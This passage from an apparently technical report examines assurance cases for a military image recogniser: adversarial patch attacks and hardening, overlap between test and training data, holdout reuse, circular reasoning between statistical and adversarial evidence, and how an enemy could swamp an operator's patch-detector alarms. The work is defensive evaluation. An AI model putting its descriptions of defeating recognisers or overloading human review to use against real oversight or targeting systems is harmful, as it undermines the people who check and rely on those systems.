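However, attackers do not always need a copy of the target system or practice against it. Carlini and Wagner also broke the detectors they studied without having copies of them, by training substitutes. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never played, and human experts learned to carry out the same attack without a computer.

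Even a weak attack would be a serious problem for the recogniser. Patches that work only 40% of the time, on a fifth of the enemy's vehicles, would make it fail on about 8% of scenes, and the enemy can keep improving the patches as long as the network is in service.

The objection also doesn't fit the claim in the assurance case, which sets no limit on what the enemy knows. If the programme office wants to rely on the enemy's ignorance, it should have the testers run the search twice, once with the full network and once with only what intelligence officers think the enemy has. The case can then give both results and how long the office expects the network to stay secret.

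## Test sets that overlap with the data used for hardening

The recogniser's assurance case reports that none of 500 attack images fooled the hardened network. Suppose the test log shows that five of them fooled it in the first run. The developer then trained the network further on those five, and the testers reran all 500 images. None succeeded, and the assurance case included only this second run.

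A reader who takes the second run at face value and generously assumes the images are random draws from the testers' patch program would conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of such images fool the network.

But only the first run used images that were new to the network. That run had five failures in 500, or 1%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.1%. The extra training may have taught the network to resist such patches in general, or only to handle those five images. If the network only memorised the five, fresh images from the same program would still fool it 1% of the time, and a fresh batch of 500 would almost certainly (99.3%) include at least one failure. The network would pass the old batch in either case, so an assessor can't use the retest to determine which happened.

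Reused images are easy to spot. A test set can also overlap with the hardening data in ways that leave no file in both:

| Overlap | Example from the recogniser | Would a search for identical files find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reused attacks | The five images that fooled the network are in the hardening data and in the retest | Yes |
| Near-duplicates | Both sets contain frames of one flight, or the same tank on the same test range | No |
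| Shared generator | One patch program made the patches for hardening and for testing | No |
| Reused held-out set | The developer never sees the test images but adjusts the network after each score | No |

### Growth testing and demonstration testing

In reliability growth testing, engineers look for faults, fix them and test again to improve the system. In a reliability demonstration, they freeze the design and run it on a random sample to estimate how often it fails. Growth testing works best with hard cases, because a test that finds no faults gives the developer nothing to fix. A demonstration needs cases that the system has not trained on, in the proportions that the claim describes.

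The five successful attack images were excellent growth data, but once the developer had trained on them, they were no longer evidence about new images. Rerunning them still shows whether the fix worked, and rerunning the other 495 shows whether the extra training broke something. The developer wrongly reported this check as if it measured a failure rate.

Growth testing can produce useful figures if each batch of images is tested before it is used for training. Testers make 500 new images, count how many fool the network, and only then give the batch to the developer for hardening. Suppose four successive batches produce 5, 4, 2 and 1 failures. The network had not been trained on any of these images when the testers ran them, so the falling count suggests that hardening is helping against the patch program in general. But none of the four counts measures the final network, because the developer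 changed it again after the fourth batch. To support a claim about that network, the developer has to stop training and the testers have to make a fifth batch. If the fifth batch leads to another fix, it becomes growth data too, and the demonstration needs a sixth batch.

The statistical leg has the same problem. If the recogniser had missed two of its 4,603 test scenes, and the developer had trained it on those two before a rerun with no failures, the 4,603 successes would no longer support the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000.

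### Near-duplicates

Suppose a developer has video from 30 flights and puts a random 80% of the frames in the training set and the other 20% in the test set. No frame is in both sets, but the frames just before and after a test frame each have an 80% chance of being in the training set, so about 96% of test frames have at least one neighbour there. The test then mostly measures whether the network can recognise pictures almost identical to ones it was trained on.

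Scientists have made this mistake in many fields. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in published uses of machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers, and every field had cases of data leakage, in which the way people collect, sample or prepare the data gives the model information that it won't have in real use. One study of tissue images, for instance, used images from the same patients for both training and testing, although its claim was about new patients.

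Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better. None of the errors was visible from reading the papers, so a reviewer who sees only the summary tables of an assurance case could miss similar ones.

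Kapoor and Narayanan allow test data to share a source with training data when the claim is about conditions that depend on the training data in the same way as the test data do. For example, a camera that will only ever watch one gate can fairly be tested on images of that gate. The recogniser doesn't qualify for this exception because it will fly over places and vehicles that its developer never photographed.

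### The MSTAR radar images

The best-documented military example is MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of vehicle, mostly Soviet-designed armour. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released it in the late 1990s, and it has been the main benchmark for recognising vehicles in radar images ever since. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the vehicles in the test images have the same serial numbers and configurations as those in the training images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that all the images of one type also often have the same background.

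Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network could identify vehicles from the background alone. A modern network trained and tested on whole images identified the right vehicle 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

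The ground alone contains enough information for a high score, but this does not prove that a network given the whole image uses the ground, because a network that saw only the vehicle scored 98.5%. To test whether networks use the background, Shaya turned to ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. A network trained on two of the settings was right on 96.8% of new images from those two, but on only 22.8% of images from the other three. Training and testing it on the vehicle alone raised its score on the other three settings to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

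The background accounts for only part of the fall, since a network that sees only the vehicle still fails on most images from new settings. Near-duplicate images probably account for some of the 96.8% too. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost the same, and warns against splitting them at random. The standard test for ATRNet-STAR splits its images at random, 70 to 30.

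Viewing angle also affects accuracy. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network scored between 83% and 89% on new images from its single training angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, it averaged 57%. MSTAR's training and test angles are 2 degrees apart.

Shaya credits studies from 2004 and 2005 with showing that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting identical backgrounds. Pretraining on more radar data has not removed the problem. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images matched the ordinary one on whole MSTAR images, at 99.1%, but scored higher than the ordinary one when the vehicle was removed, at 79.2%. Comparing the two only on whole images would not have revealed this difference.

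The recogniser uses an ordinary camera, so these figures do not transfer directly, but programmes collect data for it in the same way. Armies own few enemy vehicles and tend to keep them at a few ranges. If the developer and the testers both photograph the same eight captured tanks on the same range, the network can pass the test by recognising those tanks or that range.

### One generator for both sets

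Patches from one program tend to look alike, and a network hardened on some of them may learn to ignore the features they share. New patches from the same program would then fail to fool the network, while a patch from another program might still fool it.

*The Unseen Adversaries* shows how narrow this learning can be. Its detectors only had to classify images as containing a patch or not, and each was trained on images with one patch design. The best type of detector was right about 99% of the time on new images with the same design. On the other nine designs, which came from the same published set, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one collection of photographs and 76.9% on another. The types of detector that did best on the familiar design were among those that lost the most accuracy on the others, so a developer who chose a detector by its accuracy on the familiar design would have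 picked a poor one. The paper warns that such high accuracy can give a "false sense of security".

That result is about spotting patches. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, came closer to the recogniser's case by hardening a detector of people over several rounds. In each round they made patches against the current network, trained a new network on them, and tested it on held-out patches from the same program. Hardening improved detection against the held-out patches, but detection was still worse than when plain grey squares replaced the patches.

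In the experiment by Bayer and colleagues, patches made against an already hardened network did more damage, on average, than patches made against the original one. Testers should therefore make their attacks against the final, frozen network, even if they have older images that the developer has never seen. When the team trained only on the three newest patches, the next network became worse at resisting the previous round's patches. Keeping all the old patches in training solved that problem, but the risk of losing earlier resistance is another reason to rerun old attacks after each fix.

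Hardening can also teach a network a shortcut that a one-sided test doesn't detect. Bayer and colleagues put patches on only a quarter of the people in their training images, because a detector that sees too many may treat the patch as part of the object and report false detections. The recogniser's 500 test images all show an enemy vehicle with a patch. A network that had learned that a patch means an enemy vehicle would pass every one, but would also mistake a farm lorry with the same pattern on its roof for one. To catch this, the testers would also need images of patches on lorries and on empty ground.

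Developers have a practical reason for hardening on a small stock of stored patches. *IPG* (2025) explains that making a new patch at every training step is impractical for networks that find objects in a scene, because the patch could go in too many positions. The stored patches are then also the easiest source of test images.

### Repeated use of a held-out set

A test set can lose its value even if the developer never sees its images. Suppose the testers keep 4,603 scenes secret and tell the developer only "pass" or "fail". A network that fails on 1 in 1,000 scenes, exactly at the claimed limit, has a 1% chance of passing. If the developer submits one such network after another and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes reaches 50% after 69 attempts, even though none is better than the first.

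Successive versions of one network usually miss many of the same scenes, which makes a lucky pass less likely than it would be if their misses were independent. Feedback from the testers makes an undeserved pass more likely. If they mention that both tanks the network missed were under trees beside a river, the developer will add riverside trees to the training data, and the next version will do better on those scenes than on the region as a whole.

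The problem is worse for public test sets. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, lists the matching backgrounds as one of that collection's two main defects. The other is that researchers know all the test images in advance, which affects how they tune their methods. The survey called for a fixed set of test images with secret labels.

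Statisticians have worked out how many times testers can reuse a secret test set. In the simplest case, the testers tell the developer only that the network failed. The second network then depends only on the training data and that result, so its chance of passing by luck is no greater than if the testers had drawn new scenes. Over a fixed number of attempts, the total chance of a lucky pass is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at or below 1% over ten attempts, the testers need a set that an inadequate network passes only 0.1% of the time. That takes 6,905 scenes, about one and a half times as many as a single attempt needs.

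This breaks down if the testers give details. If they report the number of failures each time, and ten numbers are possible, ten attempts allow ten billion exchanges, and adding up the chances over all of them gives no useful limit. Dwork and colleagues generalised the idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their guarantees depend on the whole exchange between the analyst and the secret data having a short description. They proposed a "reusable holdout", a set that the analyst can consult only through an algorithm that limits what each answer reveals. Their experiment on artificial data showed how an ordinary held-out set misleads an analyst who uses it repeatedly.

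These methods have limits. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gave an efficient method for which the data needed grow with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions takes about ten times as much data. No efficient method can do much better in general. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of wrong hypotheses, which grows with the square of the size of the holdout set. Blum and Hardt proposed that competition leaderboards follow a related rule and publish a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

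Much of this theory is about estimating averages, such as an accuracy of 80% to within a point. The recogniser's claim is about failures as rare as 1 in 1,000, and the random noise that some of these algorithms add to their answers could easily be larger than that. For a weapon, it is probably more practical to count the attempts and have the testers answer only "pass" or "fail".

### Overlap that testers cannot trace

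Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because developers train them on so much of the public internet that test questions end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 public tests and found that some base models, which have had only their initial training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking of the models. A system built on a public base model may therefore already have been trained on test questions.

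The recogniser could inherit exposure in the same way. Developers usually start from a public image network that someone else trained on millions of photographs, some of which might show the range where the testers work. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) explains that checking directly for overlap requires access to all the training data, and that indirect methods leave some contamination behind.

Contracts can make overlap harder to detect. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence that developers generate while building a model as typically proprietary and unavailable to the department sponsoring the work. To address this, the Department of Defense's manual on AI testing makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers access to the training data and its metadata.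 That covers data the contractor collected, but it may not help with a public base network whose makers never listed their training images.

### The manual's four kinds of dataset

DoD Manual 5000.101 separates the data for an AI system into four sets:

| Dataset | Where the data come from | Who has them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developer | Training the model, never evaluating its operational performance |
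| Validation | The same population as the training set | Developer | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings |
| Test | Possibly the same population as the training and validation sets | Developer and testers | Assessing the trained model's abilities and limits |
| Independent test | Existing planning scenarios, with some examples unlike the training data | Testers only | Evaluating operational performance on data new to the model |

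Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both evaluate the model in the same way. This makes it a growth set, even though it is called a test set. The manual also provides for repeating training until the model reaches the required performance, and a developer who does this with access to the test set will fit the model to it, even unintentionally. A clean score on this set should therefore carry little weight in an assurance case.

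The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three sets. That rule would have ruled out reusing the five attack images if the programme counted its hardening images as training data. It would not have ruled out the neighbouring video frames, because no frame was in both sets. It also allows one patch program to make the images for both hardening and the independent test.

The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing makes this overlap more likely. It describes a common practice in which the team sets aside 10% to 30% of the training dataset for testing, then divides that portion into a set for the developer and one or more "independent" sets for outside testers. It advises checking that the portions are statistically similar. Similar portions are good for estimating performance on more data from the same collection. But if every photograph came from one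 range, the outside testers' score will agree with the developer's even if the system performs poorly elsewhere.

The manual's requirements go beyond the instance rule. The independent set should represent operational conditions and contain examples outside the training distribution, and test plans must describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, including differences in where they came from. Testers can use these provisions to reject a set cut from the developer's own collection. But a hurried programme will satisfy only the "no common instance" requirement, because that is the part a clerk can check with a computer.

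Neither rule limits how often testers may run the independent set or what they may tell the developer afterwards. Under the manual, the set should gain new scenes over time, but the old ones stay in it. If the developer has received detailed results on the old scenes, testers should report scores on the new ones separately.

### Splitting by source

A fully independent test set contains data that the developer has never seen and shares no source with the training or hardening data. To build one, testers have to divide the data by source before anyone trains on them. For the recogniser, this means assigning each flight, site and individual vehicle entirely to either the test set or the data used for training and hardening. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the general method as block cross-validation, in which researchers keep dependent data together instead of dividing the data at random.

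Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the difference on classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, using 18 collections of prompts. The score was the area under the curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. One classifier scored 0.996 when the prompts were split at random between training and testing. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

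The cause resembles the problem with the MSTAR backgrounds. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising which collection they came from. Another classifier could identify the collection 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

| Study | Task | Test shares a source with training | Source left out of training |
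|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | Naming 40 types of vehicle in radar images | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct (new settings) |
| *The Unseen Adversaries* | Saying whether an image contains a patch | About 99% correct | 79.9% and 76.9% at best (new patch designs) |
| Fomin | Ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones | 0.996 | 0.912 (new collections) |

The same approach works for attacks. The developer can harden five trial networks, each on a different four of the five patch methods, and the testers can attack each network with the method left out. The results estimate how well the hardening recipe protects against a method not used in hardening. The developer can then harden the final network on all five methods, but the testers still have to test that network with a new one.

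Hardening carries over better within a family of attacks than between families, so a more demanding test leaves a whole family out of the hardening data. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), for example, sorted 32 attacks into five types, any one of which could be left out.

Splitting by source also shows how little evidence there is. If all five trial networks resist the method left out of their hardening, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a sixth method would work is 45%, and that assumes the methods are a random selection, which they are not. If ten left-out sites show no site-wide weakness, the limit on the chance that an eleventh site would have one is 26%, even with a thousand photographs from each site.

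### Single-use sets

Testers can protect a demonstration by collecting several sealed test sets at the start and opening one for each formal attempt. If the network fails, they give the developer the whole set, with every detail of what went wrong, and never use it for a demonstration again. The developer can use this information to fix the network, and the next attempt uses scenes that nobody has tuned for. This takes many more scenes than the "pass" or "fail" scheme, since three attempts at the recogniser's original claim would need 13,809.

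The manual supports part of this arrangement. Test organisations and a "trusted agent", whom the programme appoints to help maintain the data, must withhold the data and reserve them for independent testing. However, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that private tests run by a trusted third party prevent leaks but make it harder for anyone else to verify the results. For example, an outsider can't find a mislabelled tank in a test set that only the testers have seen. Letting cleared reviewers see each set once it is no longer used for testing would solve much of this problem.

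### The shortage of realistic attacks

All these remedies use up attack data, and realistic attack data are scarce. Before Zheng and colleagues built their collection, popular sets of images with adversarial patches contained 1,011 and 9,266 images. Theirs has 94,000 images with 94 patch designs, but its physical test used only 540 frames of 30 printed designs. These were filmed with a phone from no more than 9 metres away, much closer than an aircraft would be.

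The training and test portions of a large dataset can easily overlap. Zheng and colleagues' collection has 94 patch designs, averaging 1,000 images each, and its training portion has 56,400 images. If every design has exactly 1,000 images, the training portion contains the equivalent of 56.4 designs, so at least one design must be in both portions. A random split by image would put all 94 in both. Zheng and colleagues also ran tests that kept the tested attack type out of training, and those results are better evidence about new patches.

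Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one high-end graphics card to make a patch. At that rate, 500 different patches would take 73 days on one card, or less than a day on a hundred. Printing the patches, fixing them to vehicles and flying over them would take far longer.

Suppose the programme can afford to print and fly 60 patch designs. If it uses 45 for hardening and tests the other 15, and none of the 15 works, the 95% upper limit on the share of such designs that would work is 18%. If it tests all 60 and none works, the limit is 5%, but the network will never have trained on a printed patch. More photographs of the same designs would help little, because a design that works in one photograph will probably work in many.

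The programme could harden the network on simulated patches and save every printed one for testing, but this works only if the simulated patches are realistic enough for the network to learn something useful from them. It could also test the network on each printed design before training on it.

At the end, the developer will want to train on the last 15 designs as well, since they are the most realistic data available and would probably improve the network. But the retrained network would be untested. The programme can field the tested network and use the 15 designs to harden the next version, which will need new printed designs for testing.

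## Claims in one leg that assume the other holds

The assurance case can fail even if the programme office has fixed every problem inside the two legs, because the people who wrote each leg may have left something out, assuming that the other leg covered it. Such a gap can remain even if the 4,603 scenes are new to the network, the attack search was long and adaptive, and the patches come from designs that the developer never used for hardening.

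### The circle

The team that drew the random scenes assumed that no enemy chooses the inputs, citing the adversarial leg's finding that permitted attacks do not work. The attack team started from 500 photographs that the network already marked correctly. To extend its result to every vehicle in the region, it had to assume that the network marks ordinary vehicles correctly everywhere else, and it cited the statistical leg to support this.

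Let A be the claim that the recogniser fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes in the field, and let B be the claim that no enemy who keeps to the 5% patch rule can defeat it. The assurance case then supports "if B then A" and "if A then B". A statement of the form "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false:

| A | B | If B then A | If A then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
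| True | False | True | False |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | True |

Both statements are true in the first row and in the last, where neither claim holds. Together they imply only that A and B are either both true or both false.

The case in the last row can easily arise. Suppose the recogniser misses half of all vehicles parked under trees at dusk. Such scenes make up 1 in 5,000 of the operational profile, because the testers left deliberate hiding to the attack team. The attack team photographed its vehicles in the open at midday, because it left light and terrain to the testers. The recogniser then has a 63% chance of getting through 4,603 scenes without a failure, and all 500 patches can fail to fool it. If the enemy starts parking under trees, so that a fifth of scenes show a vehicle there at dusk, the recogniser fails on 10% of scenes even though the enemy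 has used no patches.

The circular reasoning is rarely this obvious. Section 4 might end with "Section 7 covers adversarial threats", and Section 7 might begin with "Section 4 establishes baseline performance". Both cross-references are accurate, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap between offices of the US Department of Defense. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither asks whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot looks acceptable to both.

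### When circular reasoning is sound

Some circular arguments are valid. Computer scientists often prove that one part of a system works if a second part does, prove that the second works if the first does, and conclude that the whole system works. They call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and they know fairly precisely when it is valid.

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, gave an early version for programs that communicate only by sending messages. As Stark (1986) explains in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, each program relies on a condition *r* and guarantees a condition *s*. The guarantee must hold before any message is sent, and then at each step if *r* held at every earlier step. The proof can therefore advance one message at a time, using only conditions it has already established.

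Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give an example without that order. One small program repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and another copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0, and each program guarantees that its own variable always stays at 0 if the other one does. The circular conclusion that both stay at 0 is correct here, because one variable would have to change first, and the program that changed it would have broken its guarantee while the other variable was still 0.

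The circular argument fails if "always stays at 0" is replaced with "eventually becomes 1". Each program still meets its guarantee, since it would copy a 1 if one ever appeared, but both variables stay at 0 for ever. "Always 0" can become false only at a particular instant, which makes it what computer scientists call a safety property, whereas there is no instant at which "eventually 1" fails. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, needed a different technique for "eventually" claims, similar to proving that a program finishes.

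In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin add that the two guarantees must restrict separate programs. If both guarantees were the same statement *M*, both premises would be "if *M* then *M*", which is true of any statement and so does not prove *M*.

Some real systems depend on circles of this kind. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of control computers. The computers can synchronise their clocks only if they know which of them are working, and they can tell which are working only if their clocks agree. The circle disappears once time is included, because the clocks in one round depend on the list of working computers from the round before, which depends on the clocks from the round before that. Rushby used a theorem prover to confirm that a proof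 rule built on this idea is sound.

The recogniser's assurance case meets none of these conditions:

| What makes the circular proof valid | The recogniser's assurance case |
|---|---|
| A first step holds without any assumption | Each leg needs the other from the start |
| Each guarantee relies only on earlier steps | The two claims have no order in time |
| A guarantee can fail only at a particular instant | No single missed vehicle makes "fewer than 1 in 1,000" false |
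| The guarantees restrict separate components | Both claims are about the same network |
| Someone has proved every step | Each leg leaves some doubt even when its assumptions hold |

A programme could try to imitate the rounds. In the first month, crews would check every scene themselves, so that neither leg relied on the other. After that, each month's random sample would rely on the previous month's attack search, and each search on the previous month's sample. But these links, unlike proofs, can be wrong. If each of twelve links independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 11%. The enemy can also change its methods from month to month.

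It is simpler to establish one claim without assuming the other. Rushby describes a rule in which one component guarantees an intermediate property and the second relies on it, but the first does not rely on the second. He notes that the rule cannot handle systems whose parts depend on each other. The recogniser's legs don't need to depend on each other, because the testers can collect the missing evidence directly.

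### Safety cases that presume a benign environment

Abadi and Lamport note that any component will malfunction if its surroundings are hostile enough. A circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on an input wire may produce nonsense at a voltage halfway between, so its designers write a specification that rules such voltages out. Engineers can do this when they also control what connects to the wire, but the programme office does not control the enemy.

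Many safety cases assumed an environment that could be harsh but not malicious. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined how security affects an existing safety case and summed up their position as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". In a later article with almost the same title, Netkachova and Bloomfield concluded that a significant portion of such a case has to change. Engineers must consider whether someone tampered with parts in the supply chain, which malicious events could follow deployment, and how protective measures weaken as attackers improve.

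An attacker can use a protective measure to cause harm. Guidance from the University of York discusses a vehicle with laser sensors and an emergency brake. An attacker who feeds the vehicle false data could make it hit obstacles that the sensors had detected, or apply the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. A safety case that counts the brake only as protection would miss the second attack.

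The statistical leg's assumption that its trials are representative and independent changes in the same way. In a nuclear plant, the assumption is about machinery and physics, but for the recogniser it is also about what the enemy will do. Independence fails as soon as one patch works, because the enemy will copy it onto other vehicles and the recogniser will fail on all of them for the same reason.

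Four assumptions that seem likely to recur in cases like the recogniser's let one leg borrow from the other without anyone writing it down.

### Attacks counted only where the network was right

Suppose the attack team photographed 520 vehicles and found that the network missed 20 of them with no patch. The team set those 20 aside, because its search starts only from images that the network gets right, and reported 0 successes in 500. The enemy can still use those 20 misses, so the share of vehicles that escape is 20 in 520, or 3.8%. In general, if the network misses a share *e* of vehicles without a patch, and patches hide a share *h* of the rest, the total share that escapes is *e* + (1 − *e*)*h*, but the attack team reported only *h*.

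The team can't dismiss the 20 by pointing to the statistical leg's bound of 1 in 1,000 on *e*, because that leg counts scenes and most scenes contain no enemy vehicle. If one scene in ten does, the 4,603 clean scenes include about 460 with a vehicle. Those support a miss rate below 1 in 100 vehicles at 99% confidence, a limit ten times higher than the one the team relies on.

The 20 photographs also seem to contradict the statistical leg. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, the team would have expected to set aside only about five. Either its photographs show conditions that are rare in the operational profile, or one of the two tests has gone wrong. Someone should find out which, but a report that mentions only the 500 gives readers no reason to look.

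The fix is to draw the attack images at random from the scenes used in the statistical leg, keep in the sample any that the network gets wrong, and count those as successes for the enemy. The result would then no longer depend on the other leg's claim.

### Alarms that presume rare attacks

Now suppose the developer adds a detector that looks for signs of a patch and sends suspicious scenes to the aircraft's operator instead of letting the recogniser decide. It flags 1% of ordinary scenes and 90% of attacked ones.

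In the statistical test, it flags about 46 of the 4,603 scenes. If the testers count these as failures, the system exceeds its limit ten times over. They may decide to leave the 46 out, on the grounds that the detector belongs to the adversarial leg. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 then covers only the other 4,557 scenes, which are probably the easier ones. What happens in the 46 depends on the operator, and the operator's workload depends on how many attacks there are. For 10,000 scenes a day:

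| Share of scenes attacked | False alarms | Attacks flagged | Total alarms | Attacks not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1 | about 101 | about 0.1 |
| 1 in 5 | 80 | 1,800 | 1,880 | 200 |

An operator who can check 200 alarms a day can get through all the alarms in the first row but only about 11% of those in the second. The adversarial leg assumes the detector stops 90% of attacks, but with a fifth of scenes under attack, the operator would see only about 10% of the attacks.

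Engineers who set a 1% allowance for false alarms assume that attacks are rare. They might justify this by saying that the enemy will not bother with patches that do not work. But the patches do not work because the operator checks the alarms, and the operator can check the alarms only if attacks are rare. The enemy also has a reason to make attacks common. A pattern that would never fool the recogniser still takes up the operator's time if it sets off the detector, and the enemy can paint such patterns on lorries, sheds and bare ground.

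### One operator counted twice

A programme may claim more margin by giving the operator credit for catching the system's mistakes. In the statistical leg, the operator reviews every mark before anyone acts on it and catches nine false marks out of ten. In the adversarial leg, the operator reviews every detector alarm and recognises nine patched vehicles out of ten. Each figure could come from a fair trial.

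Suppose the recogniser makes 120 marks an hour, each taking 20 seconds to review, and the detector raises 60 alarms an hour, each taking 30 seconds. Reviewing the marks takes 40 minutes and reviewing the alarms takes 30. Either task fits into an hour, but together they take 70 minutes.

The trials may also have measured different operator behaviour. Operators in an attack trial know that patches are in use and look for them, while a crew that has gone three weeks without seeing one may not be looking. Neither figure covers hidden vehicles that trigger no mark or alarm, since the operator has nothing to review.

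The programme can replace both trials with one in which crews handle both tasks at full load and attacks come without warning. The operator's catch rate in that trial will probably be lower than either earlier figure.

### Legs that tested different versions

The recogniser's assurance case reports the attack results for the hardened network but does not state which version the testers ran on the 4,603 scenes. If they ran the version from before hardening, the case combines one network's accuracy with another's robustness, and there is no evidence that either network has both.

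Hardening a classifier against small pixel changes can make it much less accurate in conditions that matter over a battlefield, such as fog and low contrast. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary classifier of small photographs with a hardened one. Under the heaviest fog in the test, the ordinary network was 77% accurate and the hardened one 44%. Under the strongest loss of contrast, the figures were 86% and 55%. Hardening helped with most kinds of noise and blur, so an average over many conditions could hide these losses.

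A version also includes the processing that images go through before they reach the network. Ford and colleagues tested another network on photographs with heavy random noise and got 57% accuracy when they added the noise in the computer's memory. On published copies of such images, which had been compressed, the same network got 10%, although a person could hardly see the difference. If an aircraft compresses its video, an attack team that works with uncompressed photographs may therefore be testing a different system from the one that flies.

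The attack test can also mislead if its decision threshold differs from the fielded system's. If the attack team's recogniser marks a vehicle at a score of 0.30 and the fielded system requires 0.50, a patch that lowers the score to 0.40 fails in the test but works in the field. The recogniser would also make more false marks at 0.30, and these would have shown up in the statistical leg if it had used the same threshold.

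Kapusta and colleagues call for programmes to control versions and configurations after fielding, verify which one is in use, and reassess the system after major changes. For a two-legged argument, these practices have to start before fielding. Each result should include digital fingerprints (short codes computed from the files) of the network, the threshold and the image-processing software. A reviewer can then confirm in minutes that both legs apply to the same system.

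### How one leg can test the other

The legs become more useful when testers look for contradictions between them. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that in an argument with a proof leg and a testing leg, a single test failure of a type the proof had ruled out reduces confidence in the proof leg to zero. The 20 photographs that the attack team set aside could similarly reduce confidence in the recogniser's statistical leg. Conversely, Ford and colleagues used random tests to check an attack search.

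Take one photograph that the network gets right and make many copies of it. To every colour value in each copy, add random noise from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a typical size *s* on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Let *m* be the fraction of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. Ford and colleagues show that if *m* is less than a half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

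−*s* × Φ⁻¹(*m*)

of an image on which the network fails. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(*m*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *m* of the area to its left. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With *s* = 0.1 and *m* = 1%, Φ⁻¹(*m*) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23.

A change of 0.23 is very small. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values, it would alter each value by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far.

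The reason is easiest to see if a flat boundary separates the images that the network gets right from those it gets wrong. Noise pushes each copy in thousands of directions at once, but only the push towards the boundary matters, and that push is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. It exceeds 0.23 in 1% of copies, so if 1% of copies fail, the boundary must be 0.23 from the original photograph. An attacker can move the photograph straight towards the boundary, so a change of about 0.23 is enough to cause an error. Half of the noisy copies are closer than that, because the noise has moved them towards the boundary.

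Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no failure region with the same *m* is farther from the typical noisy copy than one with a flat boundary. The result therefore needs no assumption about how the network works.

| Fraction of noisy copies that fail (*s* = 0.1) | At least half lie this close to a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
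| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the share of copies that fail from 1% to 0.01% raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.37. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much heavier noise (*s* = 0.6), the limit would exceed 5 only if fewer than 1 in 10^15 copies failed.

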